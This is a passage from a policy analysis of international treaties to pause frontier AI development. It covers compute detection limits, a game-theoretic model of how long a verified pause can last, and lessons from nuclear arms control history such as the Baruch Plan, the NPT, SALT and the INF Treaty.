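Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, applies only to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Inspectors could find most such facilities above the limit, chiefly with satellites, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. Detection gets much worse below the limit, and by 100 H100-equivalents a satellite image shows nothing distinctive.

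The satellite figure rests on a single open-research project, an image classifier made by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. With no examples between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the results are compatible with a detection limit anywhere from about 3,200 to 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their figure does not establish the smallest facility anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities they do not publish.

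Deliberate concealment makes larger facilities harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000. They stress that this is the least certain part of their analysis. Informers, sales records and intercepted communications could help where satellites fail, and several independent methods together are more likely to succeed than any one alone.

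A government deciding whether to trust a treaty might use a limit above 10,000, because its main worry is rivals who would try to hide, while a government planning its own inspections could reasonably hope for a lower limit.

### When the requirement falls below the limit

The time until a training run becomes too small to find depends on the starting requirement, the detection limit and the rate of algorithmic progress:

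*years = log(starting requirement ÷ detection limit) ÷ log(annual improvement)*.

At a threefold annual improvement, a tenfold fall in the necessary hardware takes about 2.1 years. At sixfold it takes 1.3 years, and at sixtyfold a little under seven months. The table starts from a dangerous system that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, and it assumes a steady rate of improvement and a training run of fixed length.

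| Annual improvement | Years until 10,000 are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The rows for threefold and sixfold progress are the better guide if nobody has trained the dangerous system yet. The sixtyfold row is closer to what might happen after somebody has trained it and others can learn from it, but even then it is pessimistic. At Scher's median of sixteenfold a year, which his main critic also prefers to the average, the necessary hardware shrinks tenfold every ten months.

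Misjudging the starting requirement has a limited effect on how much time governments have. If the dangerous system needed a million chips, ten times the assumed number, they would gain only 2.1 years at the slowest rate in the table and seven months at the fastest. Better detection also adds limited time. Halving the detection limit to 5,000 chips would add between two and eight months.

A developer who is cheating on a treaty can train for a year with a quarter of the chips needed to finish in three months. With threefold progress a year, the project would then become too small to find about fifteen months earlier. Distributed training could bring that date forward further, because the project might not need any single site above the limit.

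The dates apply only to the search for hidden facilities. Even once 10,000 chips are enough, a cheat would still need 10,000 untraced chips.

### What would slow the fall

A limit on the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress to some extent. Without larger new models, developers would have no better models to distil into smaller ones, and they would find it harder to discover which ideas work in large systems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer reduced training compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and that some improvements show little or no benefit in small experiments. If much of past progress came from ideas that mainly help at large scale, a freeze on large runs would prevent much of the progress expected in future.

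The Epoch AI newsletter suggests, though, that most of the improvement came from better training data. It cites as evidence that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A developer can select, correct and generate data without exceeding a limit on training. A treaty that restricted new model designs but not data could therefore miss the larger source of progress.

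Slower growth in research effort would probably also help. Recent rapid progress came while leading AI companies were more than doubling their research staff each year. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, so each further gain takes more work. If the number of researchers stopped growing, they never duplicated one another's work, and training followed the same pattern as inference, efficiency would improve about sixfold over five years, compared with about a hundredfold if staff numbers kept growing as before. A tenfold fall in the hardware requirement would take almost nine years instead of two and a half.

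That calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests a treaty could gain several years without stopping research altogether. Preventing the field from expanding might be enough, and would be easier to check than what each researcher was thinking about. A stricter ban would gain more time if it worked. Halving the rate of progress, so that a threefold improvement took two years, would double each of the times in the first row of the table.

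Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so research limits that began in 2032 could not undo the efficiency gains made before then. Nobody has measured how much a research ban would slow the fall in the amount of hardware needed. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to future work, and past data offer little help because no government has tried banning AI research.

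AI systems that could do research would undermine any limits on human researchers, and progress could speed up even if the number of chips stayed the same. In Tadepalli's simulations, automated research led to self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. The most important input was the rate of efficiency progress, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

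## How long a pause can hold once it has begun

Even a treaty that starts in time may not last. While two countries pause AI development, factories keep making chips, so a country that secretly resumes work can move faster in the second year of the pause than in the first. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled this problem mathematically. In his main example, inspections begin to cost more than the agreement is worth after about nineteen months.

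### Why the response window shrinks

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The pause begins when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it would have less left to copy as the gap narrowed. About 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries, and as these run out it has to rely on its own slower research.

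In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

*catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ*,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9 and δ is 13 per cent, the follower needs about 12 months.

In a joint pause, both countries stop and the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. After a year, each country would have four times as many chips, which would only double the speed of research because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that cheated then would start from the same capability as on the first day, but with research twice as fast, so it would catch up in 8.61 months instead of 12. If it cheated after two years, it would catch up in 5.74 months.

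The response window is the time a complying country has to detect a breakout (a secret or open return to the forbidden activity) and respond before losing its position. In the main example, the leader can restart as soon as it learns of the breakout, so its window equals the follower's catch-up time.

An inspection standard that is fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to detect cheating within a year. If the follower cheated in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month.

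### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan gives each country the same values for four possible outcomes. The units are arbitrary.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other races | 0.6 |

The values combine the risk of catastrophe, the benefit of controlling the technology and the cost of development. For example, Gan values survival at 1 and full control at 4, and assumes that if both countries pause, each has half the control, worth 2. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a development cost of 0.2, a joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

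Without inspections, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. Inspections can change the choice because a country that detects cheating in time can restart, which leaves the cheater with a payoff of only 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the country that complied also does better by restarting than by accepting a payoff of 0.6.

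A country that considers cheating must compare a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. The gamble stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that it would reveal an ongoing breakout. To give a 32 per cent chance of detection within the window, this number multiplied by the window's length must come to 0.383, which he calls the breakout temptation. Hence

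*required monitoring = 0.383 ÷ response window*.

There is also a limit to what either country will pay. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and each unit of monitoring costs 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. The table shows how the agreement's value declines up to that point, while the value of racing stays at 1.0 throughout.

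| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

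Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. With the least monitoring that deters a breakout, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Governments would probably want better odds. A 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, even on the first day, would require about 0.19 findings a month, roughly three and a half times the most that either government would pay for. If they spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, they would still have only about an even chance of catching a cheat in time. The nineteen-month figure therefore holds only if governments are willing to rely on a rival to judge that cheating is not in its own interest.

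### What moves the date

Chip growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would still support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
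| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |

Gan's example is a 36-month pause. The limit is 31.8 months because, after that, a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, an agreement would be impossible from the start because the countries would need a window of nearly 14 months and have only 12.

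Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer without making cheating more rewarding. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. If the same cut applied to the 10 per cent risk in the game, a joint pause would be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, and the countries could manage with a window of 5.44 months. But inspectors would have to check the research as well as the pause.

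The pause is harder to sustain between similar rivals. A follower that had the leader's compute but was six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much as usual, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

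If the two countries had equally capable AI, whichever one cheated would immediately take the lead, and no amount of monitoring could prevent that. An agreement could work only if a small lead did not matter. If a decisive lead required as much progress as the first 12 months of full-speed development, both countries would support the pause until month 12.4. If it required only six months' worth, they would never support the pause.

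### How far to trust the nineteen months

The model is much better evidence that the window shrinks than that it closes in month 18.9. Gan describes the date as the result of chosen inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. His study is a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all the output himself.

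AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The estimated lead is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Nobody can check the catch-up time against past data, because the United States has never stopped.

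Gan may underestimate how fast the follower can do its own research. To get a catch-up time of 12 months, he has to assume that the follower's research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which corresponds to less than 2 per cent of the leader's compute. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, or roughly a seventh as much. With Gan's diminishing returns, a seventh of the compute would support research at about 38 per cent of the leader's speed. His variations suggest that a pause could then hold for only three or four months. This comparison is crude, because neither country uses all its chips for frontier research, but it suggests that Gan's assumption could be far off.

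The assumption about chip growth errs in the other direction, making the pause look shorter than it would be. It has the world's stock of chips doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI more recently put the growth in capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

The values assigned to the outcomes have even less support. Gan says that no evidence guides the numbers for survival and control. The game also assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, while his simulation of the same scenario gives 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause would make a race more survivable, and the threat would become believable after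 6.1 months. But by month 10.4 monitoring would be too expensive. On these figures, the agreement would have to survive its first six months without a working deterrent, and would then have one for a little over four months.

The agreement also fails if the technology is assumed to be much safer. If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent risk, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day, but the countries would gain so little from the pause that they would stop supporting it almost immediately.

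Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited the full 36 months would get ahead only temporarily. Once ahead, it would have nobody left to copy, and the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower would have to use its lead for something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

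*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges agreements by how much cheating would raise a country's chance of winning the race. By that test, Gan's follower would gain little from a breakout, and the pause might hold for much longer than nineteen months. The paper also argues that good verification can make an agreement more stable by preventing a country that cheats from building a large lead.

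Even on Gan's assumptions, the pause is possible but not certain. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will race, even though they could afford the necessary inspections. Gan also treats each review date separately and does not model repeated renewals. Two governments that knew their agreement would stop benefiting them in month 19 might start preparing to leave in month 17. But the prospect of renewing a valuable agreement might also make them more cooperative.

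The cost of monitoring includes only the resources it requires. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security. Governments would refuse some inspections they could easily afford if inspectors might learn military secrets.

A nineteen-month pause could still be very useful. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7 per cent. A third year lowers it only to 2.3 per cent. However, these results assume that the danger from the follower ends when the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader stops the follower. If both countries carry on until they finish, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 per cent risk.

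### Starting the clock late

Gan counts months from the start of the pause and does not compare earlier and later signing dates. His closest result to such a comparison is a simulated race at full speed, in which the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9. If a pause began at that point, and the window then shrank as it does in the main example, both countries would support the pause for about a year instead of 19 months. This estimate is a rough inference, because more capable AI would also make secret research more productive.

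A larger stock of chips would shorten the initial window if the gap in capability stayed the same. But the gap can also change during a race, and a leader that pulled away might have more time to respond than it has now. The effect of delay therefore depends heavily on whether the rivals become more alike. Gan calculates that if the follower copied nothing, an agreement could begin at the usual monitoring cost only if the leader was at least 4.9 months ahead of a rival with a quarter of its compute, or 7.3 months ahead of one with half.

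This complicates Plan A's pause in 2035. Forethought reports that under the plan the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20 per cent, so China would have more than half the US total. With research open to everyone, the United States might not have a 7.3-month lead to protect.

Slower chip growth could make up for some of this. In the main example, the stock of chips grows about ninefold by month 18.9. If the agreement ends at roughly ninefold growth, a pause could last a little over two years if the stock grew between 2.6-fold and threefold a year, and just over three years if it doubled every year. This rule is only approximate, since Gan's agreement survives until the stock has grown about twelvefold when chips double every three months.

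The stock of chips would grow more slowly during Plan A's pause than in Gan's. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year, which countries would enforce by trading permits for compute. Figures that Forethought quotes from the plan imply annual growth of between 26 and 100 per cent from 2034 to 2040. At those rates, the stock would take about 3 to 9.5 years to grow ninefold. For a pause to last five years, growth could be no more than about 55 per cent a year, and nearly equal rivals would still be a problem.

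If the stock stopped growing, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking, though in practice better algorithms could still shorten it. The model assumes that complying countries stop all capabilities research, but outsiders might publish a more efficient method that a cheat could use.

*AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, suggests adjusting the agreement when that happens. The approach comes from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A treaty would set its limits so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to get from permitted AI to a dangerous system. The extra time allows for mistakes, since a breakout that officials expected to take three years might take one. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the treaty's authority could reduce the number of chips each company may hold or order the destruction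 of the most advanced models.

Unlike Gan's test, this one measures how far countries are from a dangerous system, rather than how far they are from each other. Two countries with equally advanced AI could pass it if both were far enough from danger. But the essay puts full automation of AI research only one or two years away at current rates, so a treaty signed now might already have to make countries destroy some existing models to restore a margin of two or three years. Governments would probably find that much harder than stopping where they were, and they would have more to destroy with each year of delay.

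Countries could also agree to a shorter pause. Gan suggests scheduling the restart before the response window becomes too small, or requiring faster detection as the pause goes on. An early restart makes sense only if the world is safer by then. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it unclear which conditions countries should use to decide when to relax their limits.

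## Nuclear agreements that came after the weapons

Nuclear arms control has nearly always been late. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the first treaty to seriously restrict the nuclear powers' weapons programmes took effect in 1963, when four countries had the bomb. Some later agreements worked well even though the weapons were already in service. Others failed, but not always because they came too late.

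### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would take control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The United States already had a nuclear arsenal by then, but the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 29 August 1949, so the plan could still have prevented a second arsenal.

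The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should take the first risk. According to an account published by the IAEA, the United States would hand over its technical knowledge first, then its nuclear plants and bomb material, and finally its finished weapons. The authority would start with a survey of the world's uranium, so foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union long before the Americans had to surrender any bombs. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

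The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The *New York Herald Tribune* report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* dates the vote to 30 December, while the US Department of Energy's history dates it to 31 December and calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The ten votes illustrate this, but they had little effect without the support of the Soviet Union, the one country that was building a bomb.

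The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* argues that the Soviet test of 1949 effectively ended the chance to create a central atomic authority. That may be true, but the plan had failed more than two years earlier, so it is better evidence about the effects of distrust than of lateness. An early agreement requires the country that is behind to stay behind, and Stalin's government preferred to catch up. Whichever country was trailing in AI could object to an early treaty for the same reason.

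### Why nobody could verify abolition

By the mid-1950s, a complete ban on nuclear weapons had become much harder to check. Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states make in large plants that inspectors can watch. But a few kilograms of the finished material are enough for a bomb and are easy to hide. To verify that a country has no weapons left, inspectors must therefore work out how much material it has ever made and compare that with what it hands over.

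Even an honest government can't do this exactly. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, they showed that the country had acquired about 111 tonnes since 1944. The books and the measured stock differed by 2.8 tonnes. IAEA inspectors treat 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the discrepancy was equivalent to

2,800 ÷ 8 = 350 bombs.

Most of it probably came from measurement errors and material stuck in pipes and equipment, but a foreign inspector could not have been sure of that.

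American negotiators drew attention to the problem of past production in March 1955. On 10 May, the Soviet Union conceded the point in a disarmament proposal to a UN subcommittee in London, acknowledging "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making nuclear weapons in secret. Until then, Soviet diplomats had often demanded a simple ban without serious inspection. The new proposal still called for complete nuclear disarmament, in two stages of a year each, even though inspectors might miss secret weapons. It partly addressed this contradiction by suggesting control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, which could warn of a surprise attack even if they couldn't find hidden bombs.

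It also included the first proposal by a great power to ban nuclear tests. Verified abolition was ruled out because nobody could be sure how much plutonium had been made in the past, but a narrower agreement to ban tests was still possible because it did not depend on knowing that.

The U.S. government was moving in a similar direction. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records a meeting sixteen days after the Soviet proposal, at which Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, recommended that the United States stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons. He raised the possibility of controlling bombers, missiles and other means of delivery instead, to prevent a surprise attack. Eisenhower agreed that a ban on nuclear weapons had little chance of removing the danger.

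Vice President Nixon pointed out that any system would eventually have to include China. Stassen replied that this could wait five or ten years. He said the United States would keep a large nuclear force in the meantime, so it wouldn't need to worry much if the Soviets smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese.

Stassen's reply explains why a threshold can rule out one kind of treaty but not others. Twenty hidden bombs add 1 per cent to an arsenal of 2,000, but they are a monopoly in a world that has abolished nuclear weapons. A treaty that allows large stocks can therefore tolerate some cheating, while one that allows none needs an almost perfect count. Plan A relies on similar reasoning when it lets legal AI projects outgrow the hidden chips.

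The problem of past production was only one reason the 1955 talks failed. Evangelista (2011), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, an article first printed in 1990, used declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not want an agreement at the time, although the two sides were close on the main terms by May. In September, Stassen placed a "reservation" on all the positions his government had taken before that summer's Geneva summit. A delegate quoted in the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955) complained in December that the technical difficulty of supervising abolition had become the main source of controversy. The difficulty was real, but it could also give a government that didn't want a treaty a reason to refuse one.

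Negotiators gradually separated other measures from the total elimination of nuclear weapons. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957) reports that the Soviets were willing to discuss such measures separately, and lists stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as one of the American objectives. Formal talks on a test ban opened in October 1958. The nuclear powers in the talks stopped testing until 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation between great powers, classes this moratorium as a partial success that later failed.

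In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, because the three countries had failed to agree on inspections for them. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside the others' territory, since those tests release radioactive debris that spreads across borders. The treaty came eighteen years after the first nuclear explosion and did not stop the arms race, but it ended most of the fallout.

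Past production can sometimes be checked. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors studied its plants and operating records, and reported in 1993 that they had found no sign of missing material. The programme was small, and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed. The case suggests that good records, of chip sales as well as uranium, are worth keeping before anybody agrees on a treaty.

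### A treaty with a date in its text

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) accepted that some countries already had nuclear weapons and aimed to prevent others from acquiring them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, members can share in civilian nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

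The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off. Because the date had already passed, no government could rush to test a bomb before it and claim the privileges of a nuclear power. An AI treaty could do the same, for example by exempting only models trained before a past date. If negotiators instead announced a future date, developers would have an incentive to finish their largest training runs before it.

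The delay still increased the number of nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, so a treaty with a cut-off at the end of 1959 would have recognised three nuclear powers instead of five. France and China might not have joined such a treaty, since both refused to join the actual one until 1992, even though its terms favoured them.

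Much of the delay in reaching the NPT came from a dispute about alliances, not inspections. The United States had considered a NATO nuclear force that included West Germany, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed such a force. The United States gave up the idea, and in August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts. CNA counts the agreement on NATO nuclear sharing that led to the NPT as a successful case of cooperation between rivals.

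The NPT's inspections took less time to arrange because the IAEA already existed. As the notes to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* point out, governments had founded the agency in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT, so the NPT could assign inspections to it. No comparable agency exists for AI.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, but several of the countries that could most easily have built a bomb had not yet ratified it. After India's nuclear test in May 1974, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that stayed out. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The test was a visible failure of nonproliferation, but it helped to strengthen the treaty, partly because a few suppliers controlled technology and materials that the remaining countries needed.

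### Whether the NPT worked

Early forecasts of the number of nuclear states were much too high. In October 1960, during the presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. In March 1963, as president, he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975.

| Date | Kennedy's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
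| 1975 | 15 to 20 | 6 or 7 |

The higher figure for 1975 includes India, which had exploded a device but called it peaceful, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine.

The first forecast, Kennedy's, had already failed by 1964, before the NPT existed. He was counting countries that could build a bomb, and many of them turned out not to want one, or preferred the protection of an ally that had one. The treaty may explain some of the later restraint, but the gap between the forecasts and the outcome, which its supporters often cite, can't show how much.

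Statistical studies have tried to separate the treaty's effect from other causes. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviews thirteen of them. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The evidence is limited because few countries have built a bomb and most kept their programmes secret. Historians also disagree about when some programmes began and ended, and changing a few dates can change a study's conclusion.

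The greater difficulty is that countries choose whether to join. A government with no interest in the bomb loses little by signing and gets help with civilian nuclear power. If most members are like that, members will proliferate less than non-members even if the treaty has no effect. Some governments may have wanted a bomb but joined under pressure from allies. In other countries, a new leader who wanted a bomb may have inherited the treaty from a predecessor and found that expelling the inspectors would reveal the plan. The treaty constrains both groups, but researchers can't easily identify them, because every government has reason to say it never wanted a bomb.

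In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to get round this. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched members with very similar non-members. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was nearly six times as high for non-members (6.65 per cent) as for members (1.14 per cent).

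Matching removes only differences that researchers can measure. A government that had privately decided against the bomb would be both more likely to join and less likely to start a programme, so the method would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this limit, but their checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

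The record of individual countries suggests that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has had a real but incomplete effect. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. Yet Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The dispute was never settled, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

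The treaty therefore seems to have made building a bomb slower, riskier and more conspicuous. It did not make building one impossible, and it did little to stop countries that refused to join, such as India and Israel.

### Multiple warheads and the wrong unit

In August 1968, the United States first flight-tested missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. Planners worried about MIRVs because they give an advantage to the side that shoots first. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy an enemy missile in its silo, 100 missiles can destroy at most 50 silos with one warhead each, but at most 150 with three.

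A ban on multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) would have been easiest to verify before testing finished, because other countries can observe missile flights from a distance and no military would rely on a system it had never flown. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, the American MIRV programme was already well advanced, but the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV.

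In 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs that favored its own side. The Americans proposed to stop testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have kept the Soviets from learning what the Americans had already learned from their tests. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let them catch up, and the Americans could not have verified the production ban from outside. The United States began to deploy MIRVs that June. Henry Kissinger, who was President Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

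The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years but did not limit warheads. The United States went on to fit 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each, and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each:

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 = 6,610 warheads on 1,046 missiles.

The Soviet Union flight-tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and soon deployed them too. Both countries could greatly increase the number of targets they threatened without exceeding the agreement's limits on launchers.

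SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but it did not stop the dangerous shift to putting several warheads on each missile. A compute treaty would have a similar weakness if it capped chips while research on algorithms continued.

Verification took about two decades to catch up with missiles that carried multiple warheads. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, counted every missile of a given type as carrying multiple warheads if any missile of that type had flown with them. The United States never ratified that treaty. START I, from 1991, allowed inspectors to check how many warheads deployed missiles held. Together, the counting rule and the inspections made it practical to limit warheads, which had once seemed impossible to count.

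The ban came in START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, more than 24 years after the first flight test. It would have removed multiple warheads from all land-based missiles. The US Senate approved it in 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and linked its approval to the survival of a separate treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it, and the ban never took effect.

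The United States nevertheless reduced its remaining land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014. Countries can give up a deployed technology when they decide they no longer need it, but in this case that decision came after several decades of greater danger.

### Destroying missiles already in service

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the clearest example of a late nuclear agreement that worked. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union began deploying one such missile, the SS-20, in 1976. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate.

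Formal talks began in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, when the first American missiles arrived, and talks resumed in March 1985. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Within three years, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Lateness may have helped the negotiators by giving both sides weapons to trade. Before NATO's missiles arrived, Moscow would have had to give up existing weapons in exchange for the United States cancelling planned ones. This was an expensive and frightening way to reach an agreement, and it might not have worked without Gorbachev, but it contradicts the idea that every year of delay makes a deal less likely.

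Inspectors visited bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post at the gates of one missile plant in each country. A complete ban made their work easier than a numerical limit would have, because any banned missile found after the deadline proved a violation. The treaty also covered missiles with conventional warheads, so nobody had to determine what a missile carried.

The treaty allowed each side to remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile, so it did not eliminate the bomb material. In 1955, Stassen had recommended much the same emphasis on delivery systems. A missile, its launcher and its crew are far easier to count than a few kilograms of plutonium.

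Inspection rights under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001, thirteen years after it took effect. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in August 2019. The treaty had lasted 31 years, longer than most plans for an AI pause would require.

### How long the agreements took

The time from first talks to entry into force depends partly on what counts as the first talks. The table counts from the start of formal negotiations where there was one, and from the first full American draft for the NPT.

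| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Time from talks to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | None |
| Comprehensive disarmament plan | May 1954 | Never | Never | None |
| Limited test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| NPT | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.5 years |
| SALT I limit on launchers | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 3 years |
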